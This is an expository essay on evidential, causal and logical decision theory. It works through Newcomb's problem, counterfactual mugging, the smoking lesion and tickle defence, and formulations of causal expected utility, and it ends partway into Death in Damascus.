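# Evidential, causal and logical expected utility, and whether a predictor can impose its counterfactual on an agent

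## Expected utility and the three readings of "if I do this"

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between actions when it is unsure of their outcomes. Its best-known rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent scores each possible outcome of each action, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. The probability in this rule is the probability of an outcome *if the agent takes the action*, and there are three main ways to read that "if": evidential, causal and logical. They lead to the same action in most everyday choices, but to different actions in some problems.

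Many of those problems contain a predictor, an imagined being that forecasts the agent's choices very reliably and then acts or speaks based on its forecasts. The predictor may have to work out what the agent would do in various situations, which raises the question of whether the agent must interpret "would" the same way the predictor does.

### A formula with a gap in it

An *action* is something the agent can choose to do. An *outcome* is a way things may turn out, described in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and *probability* here means the agent's degree of confidence, from 0 to 1. For an action *A* with possible outcomes *O*₁, *O*₂ and so on, expected utility is

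$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(O_i \text{ if } A)\; U(O_i)$$

The expression "*P*(*Oᵢ* if *A*)" is not yet standard mathematics. It marks a gap, and each of the three readings fills it differently.

In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident that she will pass if she doesn't. If she studies, she has a dull week, and passing has utility 1 for her and failing −8. If she doesn't, she has a week of fun, and passing has utility 5 and failing −2. Studying then has expected utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

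Her chance of passing depends on what she does, and the "if *A*" in the formula takes account of that. If she mistakenly treated the result as already settled, she would conclude that she should close the books, because she is better off having had the fun whether she passes (5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8).

An outcome can depend on an act causally or evidentially. Studying makes the student more likely to pass and is also evidence that she will, so her case doesn't require choosing between the two. But one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If one toss lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next, although the first toss has no influence on the second. When the event that provides the evidence is the agent's own action, should the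 weight in the formula follow the evidence or the influence?

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case used to raise this question is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and it keeps the contents of whatever it takes. Earlier, a predictor forecast this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor is highly reliable, and the agent knows all of this. Nothing the agent does now will change what the boxes contain.

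| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Writers on decision-theory forums usually call the predictor Omega. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a web primer that favours the logical reading, describes Omega as an alien that nobody has ever seen make a mistake and that flies away before the agent chooses. The primer also includes a rule from the original version that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will decide by flipping a coin, which stops the agent from getting around the prediction by choosing at random.

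People who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, which looks like an excellent reason to take one. But in either column of the table, taking both pays $1,000 more than taking one. Philosophers have argued over the puzzle for more than fifty years, and Schwarz doesn't expect a consensus.

The formula shows where the disagreement sits. Suppose the agent cares only about money, and in proportion to the amount. Let *p* be the probability that the opaque box holds the million if the agent takes it alone, and *q* the probability that it holds the million if the agent takes both. One-boxing then has expected utility 1,000,000*p*, and two-boxing has 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so one-boxing comes out ahead exactly when *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.001. Everyone agrees about the payoffs and about how good the predictor is. What they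 dispute is whether *p* and *q* differ at all, and this depends on the reading of "if":

- Evidential decision theory (EDT) fills the gap with ordinary conditional probability, and since taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it, *p* is far above *q* and the agent should take one box.
- Causal decision theory (CDT) lets only what the action would cause vary with the action, and since the choice cannot cause a forecast that the predictor has already made, *p* equals *q* and the agent should take both.
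- Functional decision theory (FDT), the main version of the logical reading, has the agent suppose that its decision procedure gives a certain answer, with everything that depends on that answer varying too, including an accurate forecast of it, so *p* is again far above *q* and the agent should take one box.

EDT and FDT agree here, but they get there by different routes, and there are other problems in which they part.

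### "Didn't" and "hadn't"

English grammar marks part of this distinction. Von Fintel (2012), in *Subjunctive conditionals*, gives the pair of sentences that philosophers usually cite, which goes back to Ernest Adams in 1970.

The first is "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, somebody else did." Anyone who knows that Kennedy was assassinated should accept it, because somebody killed him. It is an *indicative* conditional, so we evaluate it by treating the "if" part as news about the actual world and working out what else must be true, given everything else we know.

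The second is "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." This is a *subjunctive* conditional, about a course of events that differs from the real one. To believe it, one would need something like a theory that a second gunman was ready. Such claims are called *counterfactuals*, though in decision theory the word also covers claims about the option the agent ends up taking, since the agent doesn't yet know which one that will be.

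To evaluate the indicative sentence, we add "Oswald didn't do it" to our beliefs and adjust the rest to fit. For the subjunctive, we can use the method in Arbital's primer, which is to keep the world as it was up to Oswald's decision, change that decision, and let events run forward from there. Kennedy lives in most such runs. The evidential reading of "if I do this" applies the first procedure to our own action, and the causal reading applies the second.

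In an influential 1968 analysis, Robert Stalnaker proposed that a subjunctive conditional is true when its second part is true in the nearest possible world where its first part is true. The nearest world is roughly the one most like the actual world. In 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested in a letter to David Lewis that the weights in expected utility should be probabilities of subjunctive conditionals. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this suggestion in print in 1978 and distinguished the resulting causal theory from the evidential one.

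The causal and logical readings, however, share the same grammar. Both answer a subjunctive question: if I were to take only the opaque box, would there be a million in it? A causal theorist finds the nearest world by holding the past fixed, including the forecast. A logical theorist holds fixed that the predictor correctly works out what the agent's procedure will answer, and lets the forecast change. So someone who uses "would" about an agent could mean either reading.

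### Whether the predictor has already chosen

Predictors in these puzzles often use the word "would", as in "I pay you if you would do X." To apply this rule, the predictor needs a method for deciding whether the agent would do X. It is natural to think that an agent who wants the money must adopt the predictor's method, whatever theory it held before. The *imposition claim* is that, in general, a predictor's use of a counterfactual commits the agent to calculating with the same one.

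The claim is not obvious, because it involves two different conditionals. The predictor's conditional links a situation to an action (if the agent were in this position, it would do X), while the agent's links an action to its results (if I do X, such-and-such will follow). An agent could accept the predictor's conditional as a fact about its surroundings and still evaluate its own conditional in its own way. Causal decision theorists do roughly this in Newcomb's problem. They know that the predictor enriches people who take one box, but they recommend taking both. The imposition claim therefore needs an argument, and there are three places to look for one. They should be considered separately, because an argument might succeed in one and fail in the others.

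In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts a choice that the agent will actually face. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tosses a coin, and whether it pays the agent after one result depends on what the agent would have done after the other. The payment therefore depends on a choice that the agent never gets to make. Nesov stipulates that Omega "can compute the counterfactual truth". Since the payment depends on that counterfactual, an agent that ignores it seems to ignore part of what determines its payoff. This is the most direct support for the claim that a predictor can impose its counterfactual on an agent.

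Later in 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin, which could have landed the other way, with a digit of pi that the agent has not worked out. Suppose the outcome depends on whether the digit is odd or even, and it is in fact odd. To apply its rule, Omega must now work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even, but there is no possible world in which it is. Stalnaker's analysis doesn't help, because it counts a subjunctive conditional as true whenever no possible world satisfies its if-clause, so "the agent would have paid" and "the agent would have refused" both come out true.

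In a comment under the forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012), one reader concluded that the problem is not well defined for an agent that checks the digit itself, since the check would have revealed that the digit was odd. Another participant conceded that Omega also has to compute impossible counterfactuals, so the problem now seemed about as hard to state as to solve. This suggests a different argument for the imposition claim. If stating the problem requires some theory of impossible suppositions, an agent that accepts the problem as stated has perhaps accepted that theory too.

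Some predictors, usually called oracles, only make predictions and offer no rewards. Schwarz gives an example in *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*. A time traveller offers to let the agent toss a fair coin, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. He adds that he has seen the results of today's fair coin tosses, and they will all land tails. An agent that decides to toss can be confident of losing a dollar. If the agent declines, the time traveller has told it about the actual future, in which it tosses nothing, but it is unclear whether he has told it anything about how the coin would have landed.

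Chris Leong argues in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* that, in general, an oracle's prediction must be true of the world that comes about but need not be true of the alternatives. Nesov replied in the comments that an agent that is still deciding doesn't know which of its options belongs to the actual world, so it may have to assume that the prediction is correct under every option it considers, much as it already assumes, for each option, that it takes that one. If Nesov is right, a predictor can shape the agent's counterfactuals just by being trustworthy.

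The same dispute bears on Newcomb's problem when the predictor is infallible. The $0 and $1,001,000 cells in the table require a mistaken forecast. If we stipulate that the forecast is correct under both actions, the agent chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and there is no dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this argument as an oversimplification, because an agent certain to get the million by taking one box would still have done better by taking both.

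## The evidential view: conditioning on the action

Richard Jeffrey gave the evidential reading, which relies on ordinary conditional probability, its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965):

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(O_i \mid A)\; U(O_i \,\&\, A)$$

Here *P*(*Oᵢ* | *A*) is the agent's confidence in outcome *Oᵢ* given that it takes action *A*, and *U*(*Oᵢ* & *A*) is the utility of that outcome together with that action. As long as *P*(*A*) is above zero, the conditional probability is a ratio:

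$$P(O \mid A) = \frac{P(O \,\&\, A)}{P(A)}$$

The conditional probability of *O* given *A* is the share of the agent's confidence in taking *A* that goes to cases where *O* also happens. This share is the same whether *A* causes *O*, *O* causes *A*, or some third thing causes both, so the formula needs no causal notions. It requires only a probability and a utility for each combination of action and outcome.

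### Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who take one box and 99% of the time about people who take both. With utility again equal to dollars:

- Taking one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
- Taking both: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

So an evidential agent takes one box, and would do so even with a much less accurate predictor. If the accuracy is *a*, taking one box has expected utility 1,000,000*a*. Taking both has 1,000*a* + 1,001,000(1 − *a*), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*a*. The two are equal when 2,000,000*a* = 1,001,000, so taking one box has the higher expected utility whenever *a* is above 0.5005. This threshold is barely better than chance because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

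The predictor has to be accurate for each action separately, though. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 99% of the time. But no one-boxer ever finds the million, so an evidential agent that knew this would take both boxes.

The calculation above divides the possibilities by whether the forecast was right. Dividing them instead by whether the opaque box is full, which has probability 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, gives the same totals. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* lists as a feature of Jeffrey's formula that it doesn't matter how the agent divides up the possibilities.

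The way the agent divides up the possible states matters if the agent uses unconditional probabilities. Giving fixed weights of 0.99 and 0.01 to the prediction being right and wrong favours taking one box, while giving any fixed weights to the opaque box being full and empty favours taking both. Many causal theories therefore need a rule about which division to use, as Khan notes in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023). Jeffrey's theory needs no such rule.

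### The case for following the evidence

According to Joyce's *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?* (2007), Jeffrey long held that decision theory should do without explicitly causal notions. Part of the appeal is that the agent needs no separate account of what causes what. Arif Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), states the theory as a maxim: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." He calls the quantity to be maximised *news value*. An option's news value depends on what the option indicates, and causing a result is only one way of indicating it.

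The maxim rests on the view that decisions, like other events in the world, have causes. Ahmed compares them in this respect to digestion. If earlier events shape what an agent chooses, its choice is evidence about those events and their other effects. Ahmed thinks only EDT fully accounts for this.

One-boxers can also point to their winnings and ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why aincha rich?" Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's earlier book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, gives the usual causalist answer that circumstances sometimes reward irrationality. Causalists concede that someone who foresees Newcomb's problem could rationally turn himself into a one-boxer before the prediction, if he knew how, but they still maintain that the act of one-boxing is irrational.

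The main argument for taking both boxes is dominance, since doing so pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. But without some restriction, dominance reasoning would also imply that the student in the previous section should stop studying. Ahmed allows it only when the states are evidentially independent of the options, and causalists allow it when the states are causally independent of the options. Both restrictions give the right answer for the student, but each presupposes its own side's verdict on Newcomb's problem, so the dominance principle can't settle the dispute.

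Ahmed therefore looks for other cases in which the evidential answer seems plainly right. In *Betting on the Past*, which Weirich describes, Alice must take one of two bets on the proposition *P* that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take the second bet. She is highly confident that her choice is both determined and free.

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | wins $10 | loses $1 |
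| Second bet | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If Alice takes the second bet, then almost certainly *P* is true and she wins a dollar. If she takes the first, *P* is almost certainly false and she loses a dollar. CDT recommends the first bet anyway, because it is $9 better whether or not *P* is true. Ahmed thinks this is wrong, because Alice can expect to lose the first bet. A causalist can reply that when she loses a dollar on the first bet, she would have lost ten on the second. But in that comparison she takes the second bet although the past didn't cause her to, which she regards as next to impossible. Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, accepts that Ahmed's examples support EDT but also thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT, and concludes that neither theory is right as it stands.

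Ahmed also attacks the claim that one-boxers are irrational because they could have done better. He describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the clear box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. Before looking inside, the agent must also bet on the forecast. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Suppose a causal agent takes both boxes and then, sensibly, bets that the forecast was right. It ends up with $25 whichever forecast the predictor made. Taking one box and betting that the forecast was wrong would have left it with $75 either way. So the causal agent also does worse than it knows it could have done. Weirich answers that an agent directly controls only its present choice, and that we should judge a sequence by the choices in it. This answer is coherent, but it lets causalists criticize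 a single choice because the agent could have done better, while ruling out the same criticism of a pair of choices.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The best-known objection to EDT comes from medical cases. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, a lesion (in some versions a gene) causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking. Someone who enjoys smoking has no medical reason to give it up, since giving it up does nothing about the lesion. But smoking is evidence of the lesion and so of cancer. If the pleasure is worth *u* and cancer costs *c*, Jeffrey's formula favours abstaining whenever

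$$c\,[P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{smoke}) - P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{abstain})] > u$$

David Lewis called this kind of reasoning "an irrational policy of managing the news". Many people who are unsure about Newcomb's problem find the medical cases clear. *Egan and Agents*, which defends a modified EDT, uses Huw Price's example of a chocolate lover who learns that the early stage of a migraine causes a craving for chocolate. It would be silly for him to refuse the chocolate just to have one less sign of a migraine.

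Ellery Eells replied in the 1980s that a well-informed evidential agent wouldn't abstain. His reply is known as the *tickle defence*, after a thought experiment in which the agent feels a tickle in its little finger exactly when the million is in the box. The tickle tells the agent all it needs to know, so its choice adds no further news. Eells thought that an agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires usually does the same job. Khan sets out the steps:

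1. A lesion can affect a deliberate choice only by way of the agent's beliefs and desires. Let *T* be a full description of these.
2. Given *T*, then, the lesion makes no difference to how likely the agent is to smoke: *P*(smoke | *T* & lesion) = *P*(smoke | *T* & no lesion).
3. If the agent is certain of *T*, it can drop *T* from the equation: *P*(smoke | lesion) = *P*(smoke | no lesion).
4. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so *P*(lesion | smoke) = *P*(lesion | abstain).

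Smoking is now no evidence of cancer for this agent, so it may as well smoke. *T* *screens off* the lesion from the act. A smoker who notices his craving already has evidence of the lesion, and throwing away the cigarette doesn't weaken that evidence.

The defence depends most on its first step. That step fails if the lesion works by changing how people reason, so Eells had to add that the agent believes any such influence to be negligible. The third step requires more self-knowledge than most people have. Under Jeffrey's own repair, *ratificationism*, the agent chooses the act that it will estimate to have the highest news value once it has decided. Simon Huttegger has more recently modelled how an agent might gain the required self-knowledge through deliberation, during which its probabilities shift towards whichever act currently looks better. In this model, an evidential agent two-boxes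 in Newcomb's problem. But Khan shows that the method doesn't reliably reconcile EDT with CDT in Death in Damascus, where a traveller must choose a city and Death has predicted which one. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, maintain that Eells's defence also fails against a blackmail problem of the kind now called XOR blackmail.

Eells's reasoning also leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because it treats whatever the predictor relied on as another common cause that *T* screens off. An evidentialist who wants to smoke and one-box must therefore explain how the cases differ. One possible answer is that the predictor may track more than beliefs and desires. If it can distinguish two agents who have the same *T* but go on to reason differently, the choice is still evidence about the prediction after the agent has introspected. If a lesion only produces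 cravings, smoking provides no such further evidence about the lesion.

### Robots that do not know what they like

Demski, in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, thinks the original problem is faulty for a simpler reason. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, but if they are all evidential agents who know the story, they all abstain and there is no correlation. Demski constructs a *steelman* (the strongest version of an argument) in which the correlation persists and the tickle defence can't remove it.

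The agents are robots with two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs, and the other combines them with its utilities to choose an action. The belief part has no information about the utilities and can't observe the calculation, so the robot has no tickle to notice and can learn about its own tastes only from what it does. Half the robots love smoking. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not.

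| | Hunter destroys the robot | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Demski also gives every robot a tiny chance of acting at random, so that each action sometimes happens. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than the others, smoking would not be evidence of being a smoke-lover, and they would smoke. If they always smoked, smoking would mean near-certain destruction, and they would abstain. They therefore end up smoking more often than the others, but not always.

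A commenter on the post worked out when smoking and abstaining have equal expected utility for a smoke-lover. With equal numbers of each kind of robot, this happens when smoke-lovers smoke about one and a half times as often as the random rate. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, so the expected utility of smoking is 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50. The expected utility of abstaining is also 0.5 × (−100) = −50. At a random rate of 1%, evidential smoke-lovers therefore smoke about 1.5% of the time. They give up almost all their smoking, worth 10 each time, and the hunter still destroys every one of them. Causal smoke-lovers would smoke, since smoking doesn't affect the hunter's list. Demski adds that choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because the robots have no useful earlier state of greater ignorance in which to choose it.

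Demski admits that this is a bad way to build an agent, and another commenter used the same design to argue against CDT. In the commenter's version, a smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it and −90 if not, because smoking makes it ill afterwards. The other robots get −100 from smoking in either case, and every robot gets 0 from abstaining. The hunter still destroys all the smoke-lovers, so a smoke-lover ought to smoke.

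An evidential smoke-lover smokes, because only a smoke-lover would choose to, so given that it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover and can expect about 10. A causal smoke-lover keeps its prior probability of one half and calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains. The commenter argues that both calculations are inconsistent in the same way, because the robot allows for the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover but values the outcome in that case with a smoke-lover's utilities.

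A third commenter defended CDT's answer with a story about a magic sword that rewards good people and torments evil ones. Someone who can't tell which kind he is, and knows that half of all people are evil, would be wise to leave the sword alone. A good person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it and infer that he is good, but then he would be using information the robots lack. This defence seems right about the sword. It also makes the Steelman less damaging to EDT, because it relies on the robots' strange ignorance of their own tastes. An agent that could observe its own calculation would know its tastes before acting, so the evidential and causal answers would agree in both robot problems.

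### Actions the agent is certain not to take

A different difficulty arises when an agent is certain that it won't take *A*. *P*(*A*) is then zero, so the ratio that defines *P*(*O* | *A*) is zero divided by zero, and Jeffrey's formula leaves the value of *A* undefined. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this happens whenever a deterministic agent has a sufficiently accurate description of itself and its surroundings, because such a description gives probability zero to every action except the one the agent will take. The agent can then evaluate only that action, so it can't compare its options.

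One remedy is to make the agent slightly unsure what it will do, as Demski's random actions do. Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory, and their second example shows that a tiny probability can be as troublesome as zero. An agent is almost certain to take a mediocre action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it is damaged and would give up a lot to have itself reset. Suppose the best action is worth 100, the mediocre one is worth 50, and the damage is equivalent to losing 80. The best action then scores only 20, so the agent takes the mediocre one. The conditional probability correctly describes the unusual circumstances in which this agent would take the best action, but the agent wants to know what would happen if it took that action in its present circumstances.

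The same trap arises in Newcomb's problem for an agent that always intends to take both boxes and takes one only through a random fault that the predictor can't foresee. The predictor forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent therefore expects $0 given that it takes one box and $1,000 given that it takes both, so Jeffrey's formula favors taking both. The figure of $990,000 holds only for an agent that thinks it might one-box in a way the predictor would have foreseen.

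Some philosophers avoid the division by zero by treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. *P*(*O* | *A*) can then have a value even when *P*(*A*) is zero. But without the ratio, the agent can't calculate that value from its other beliefs, so something else has to determine it. If a judgement about what *A* would cause determines it, EDT is no longer free of causal notions.

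### When it is best to do nothing

The tickle defence suggests a general policy for evidentialists. When an action and an outcome have a common cause, evidentialists can remove the misleading correlation by conditioning on that cause, or on something between it and the action. In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (*Ergo*, 2022), Vassend argues that this policy can't recover all of causal reasoning, using an example that contains neither a predictor nor a lesion.

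A computer works well most of the time but occasionally freezes. Its owner has no technical skill, and there is no repair shop nearby. He should leave it alone, for two reasons: leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work, and tinkering will make that less likely. He can see this without knowing any exact probabilities. In evidential terms the two reasons become:

- *P*(works | leave alone) = *P*(works)
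- *P*(works | tinker) < *P*(works), for every way of tinkering

These two claims can't both be true if there is any chance that he tinkers. *P*(works) is an average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely he is to do each thing, so it can't equal one of them if all the others are lower. The usual remedy is to condition on a common cause, but there isn't one here. An owner who is certain to leave the computer alone can accept both claims, but then his opinion about tinkering is conditional on an action of probability zero.

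The causal version avoids this conflict by keeping two sets of probabilities, one for the undisturbed computer and one for the computer after an intervention. Suppose the computer works when two parts match, the first part is equally likely to be in either of two states, and the second copies the first correctly 90% of the time. Leaving the computer alone changes nothing by definition, so it works with probability 0.9. If the owner forces the second part into a fixed state, he breaks the link between the parts and the probability falls to 0.5.

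An evidentialist can give up the first claim and say that leaving the computer alone slightly *raises* the probability that it works. Suppose it works through a given week with probability 2/3 if left alone and 1/3 if the owner tinkers, and there is a 10% chance that he will. *P*(works) is then about 0.63, leaving the computer alone raises this to about 0.67, and EDT recommends leaving it alone. Vassend objects that the owner can no longer take *P*(works) from the computer's past record, since it now depends on how likely he thinks he is to tinker. This problem seems minor, because the record was made while nobody was tinkering and it is natural to use it for *P*(works | leave alone) instead.

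Vassend's stronger point is that evidentialists must justify their conditional probabilities without causal assumptions if EDT is to remain distinct from causal decision theory. If they may choose these probabilities on any grounds, they can set *P*(cancer | smoke) to whatever a causal theorist would use, and the two theories no longer disagree about the lesion. The owner can get the right answer from Jeffrey's formula, but his reason for applying the old record only to leaving the computer alone seems to be a causal assumption, that tinkering would interfere with how it works.

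## The causal view: counting only what the action brings about

The computer owner leaves his machine alone because he thinks that tinkering would interfere with it. Causal decision theorists build that kind of judgement into the formula for expected utility. In Gibbard and Harper's version of 1978, the formula is

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(A \mathbin{\square\!\!\rightarrow} O_i)\; U(O_i \,\&\, A)$$

where "*A* □→ *O*" abbreviates the subjunctive conditional "if the agent were to do *A*, *O* would happen". The weight on an outcome is the agent's confidence that this conditional is true.

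### Four ways to write the formula

Suppose that half of all people are disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem and half to take both, and that 99% of each group act in character. The predictor reads the disposition perfectly and fills the opaque box for those disposed to take one. An agent that doesn't know its own disposition should then have these probabilities:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
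|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Agent takes both | 0.005 | 0.495 |

An evidential agent uses the probability that the opaque box is full given that the agent takes one box, which is 0.495/0.5 = 0.99. Gibbard and Harper use the probability of the counterfactual "if I took one box, the opaque box would be full". Taking one box wouldn't change the contents, so the counterfactual is true exactly when the box is full, which has probability 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5.

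Their formula runs into trouble with chance. If the agent were to flip a coin, would it land heads? Perhaps neither "it would land heads" nor "it would land tails" is true, and then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the weights don't add up to one. In 1981 David Lewis avoided conditionals altogether by summing over *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what it does now. With *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on for these hypotheses, the formula is

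$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(K_i)\; U(K_i \,\&\, A)$$

Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses. Under one, the agent gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. Under the other, it gets nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. Each has probability 0.5 in the example. "The forecast is right" isn't a dependency hypothesis, because its truth depends on what the agent does.

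*Imaging*, which James Joyce uses in his version, changes the whole probability distribution. Conditioning on one-boxing deletes the bottom row of the table and scales up the top row. Imaging on one-boxing moves each probability in the bottom row to the nearest possibility in the top row, which is the one with the same box contents. So 0.005 moves to "full" and 0.495 moves to "empty", and each ends at 0.5. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) illustrates the difference with a Rolex. Owning one is evidence that you are rich, so conditioning on owning one raises the probability that you are rich. But buying one makes you poorer, so imaging on owning one lowers that probability.

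Judea Pearl's version starts from a causal model, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. In the example, one arrow runs from the agent's disposition to its choice, and another from the disposition to the forecast, which settles the contents of the box. To calculate the effect of an *intervention*, written do(*A*), we cut every arrow into the action, set the action to *A*, and leave the rest of the model alone. If *c* stands for the disposition, the two calculations are

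$$P(\text{full} \mid A) = \sum_c P(c \mid A)\,P(\text{full} \mid c) \qquad P(\text{full} \mid do(A)) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{full} \mid c)$$

Once the arrow is cut, the choice is no longer evidence about the disposition, so the second sum uses the unconditional probability of each disposition. The result is again 0.5.

According to the encyclopedia, the four versions agree whenever their background assumptions hold, but those assumptions can fail. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* warns that different definitions of causal expected utility may not be equivalent.

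The usual slogan, that an agent should choose the act with the best effects, can also mislead if taken literally. Kment describes a person who has a button, as does Mary. If anyone presses a button today, a government department will improve the world tomorrow, and any presses after the first have no effect. He is certain that Mary will press hers tonight whatever he does. If he presses first, his act causes the improvement, and if he doesn't, Mary's does. The slogan therefore favours pressing, but he has no reason to press, because the world improves either way and he doesn't care who causes it. Gibbard and Harper's formula correctly scores the two options equally, because the score depends on what would happen under each option, not on whose act would cause it.

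### Newcomb's problem for any probability

The probability of 0.5 came from one imagined population, so let *q* be any probability the agent assigns to the opaque box being full. The choice has no influence on the contents, so the same *q* applies to both options. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, which is $1,000 better for every *q*. An agent that is nearly sure the box is empty (*q* = 0.01) compares $10,000 with $11,000, and one that is nearly sure it is full (*q* = 0.99) compares $990,000 with $991,000. As an agent becomes surer that it will take both boxes, it also becomes surer that the predictor foresaw this, so *q* falls. Both totals fall by the same amount, so the agent never has a reason to change its mind.

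Two-boxers can make their case without the formula. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and the agent gets them under either option, so its choice only determines whether it also gets the $1,000. Suppose a friend who helped to fill the boxes has agreed to signal which option is better. She will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, because taking both adds $1,000 in either case. The agent can therefore follow her advice without looking at the signal. Two-boxers compare one-boxers' winnings to the wealth of people who fly business class, who are rich on average but didn't become rich by buying the ticket.

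The same chapter supports this point with an exercise credited to Brian Skyrms. Before the agent chooses, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the boxes unless the agent pays a large sum. An agent that saw the contents would take both boxes, whatever they were. If the predictor is also 99% accurate about agents that see the contents, an evidential agent expects $11,000 if the contents are revealed and $990,000 if they are not, so it would pay $100,000 to stay ignorant. A causal agent would pay nothing, since it would take both boxes anyway.

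Some cases with this structure need no predictor. Suppose two prisoners each get 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets 8 years. One of them is 80% confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will make the same choice as her. By Jeffrey's formula, she should stay silent, because she expects 2.4 years if she does and 4 if she confesses. A causal theorist would tell her to confess, because that shortens her sentence whatever her partner does.

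### Why the supposition must not run backwards

Whether Gibbard and Harper's formula favours two-boxing depends on how we read "would". Someone might say, "If I were to take one box, I would have been the kind of person who takes one box, so the predictor would have filled it." On that reading, "one-box □→ full" is very probable and the formula favours one-boxing. The speaker has reasoned from the act back to its causes and then forward to their other effects, which philosophers call *backtracking*. Causal decision theory needs a reading of "would" that excludes backtracking.

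In the encyclopedia's example, a sensible person standing at the edge of a cliff might reason that she would never jump without a parachute, so if she were to jump, she would have one and would land safely. This may be a sound inference from the news that she jumped, but it is disastrous as advice about whether to jump, because jumping wouldn't give her a parachute.

Lewis's 1979 account of counterfactuals rules this out. As in the Oswald example, we keep the past as it was, except for the smallest change that lets the act happen, and then let events follow the actual laws of nature. The woman on the cliff has no parachute, so she has none when we suppose that she jumps. The forecast in Newcomb's problem likewise stays as it was.

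Besides the past, we must hold some later events fixed. Suppose you refuse an offer of lottery ticket 17, and a random draw then picks 17. It seems true that you would have won if you had bought the ticket, so we hold the draw fixed. But if the company had used a different machine, 17 might not have come up. Kment explains the difference by causation, because the choice of machine influences the draw and your purchase doesn't. If he is right, we must know what an act influences before we can evaluate the counterfactuals in the formula. We could still use the formula, but we couldn't get the agent's causal beliefs from those counterfactuals.

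### Death in Damascus

The value of *q* doesn't affect the answer in Newcomb's problem, but it does in another problem Gibbard and Harper described. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death will wait in the city listed in Death's appointment book, which was written weeks ago from a very reliable forecast. The man survives if he is in the other city.

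Let survival be worth 10 and death 0. If the man starts out 60% confident that the book says Damascus, staying has a causal expected utility of 4 and leaving has 6, so he sets off for Aleppo. But as he rides, he becomes more confident that he will end up in Aleppo, and therefore that the book says Aleppo. For a nearly perfect forecast, the value of each city is about

$$EU(\text{city}) \approx 10 \times [1 - P(\text{he goes to that city})]$$

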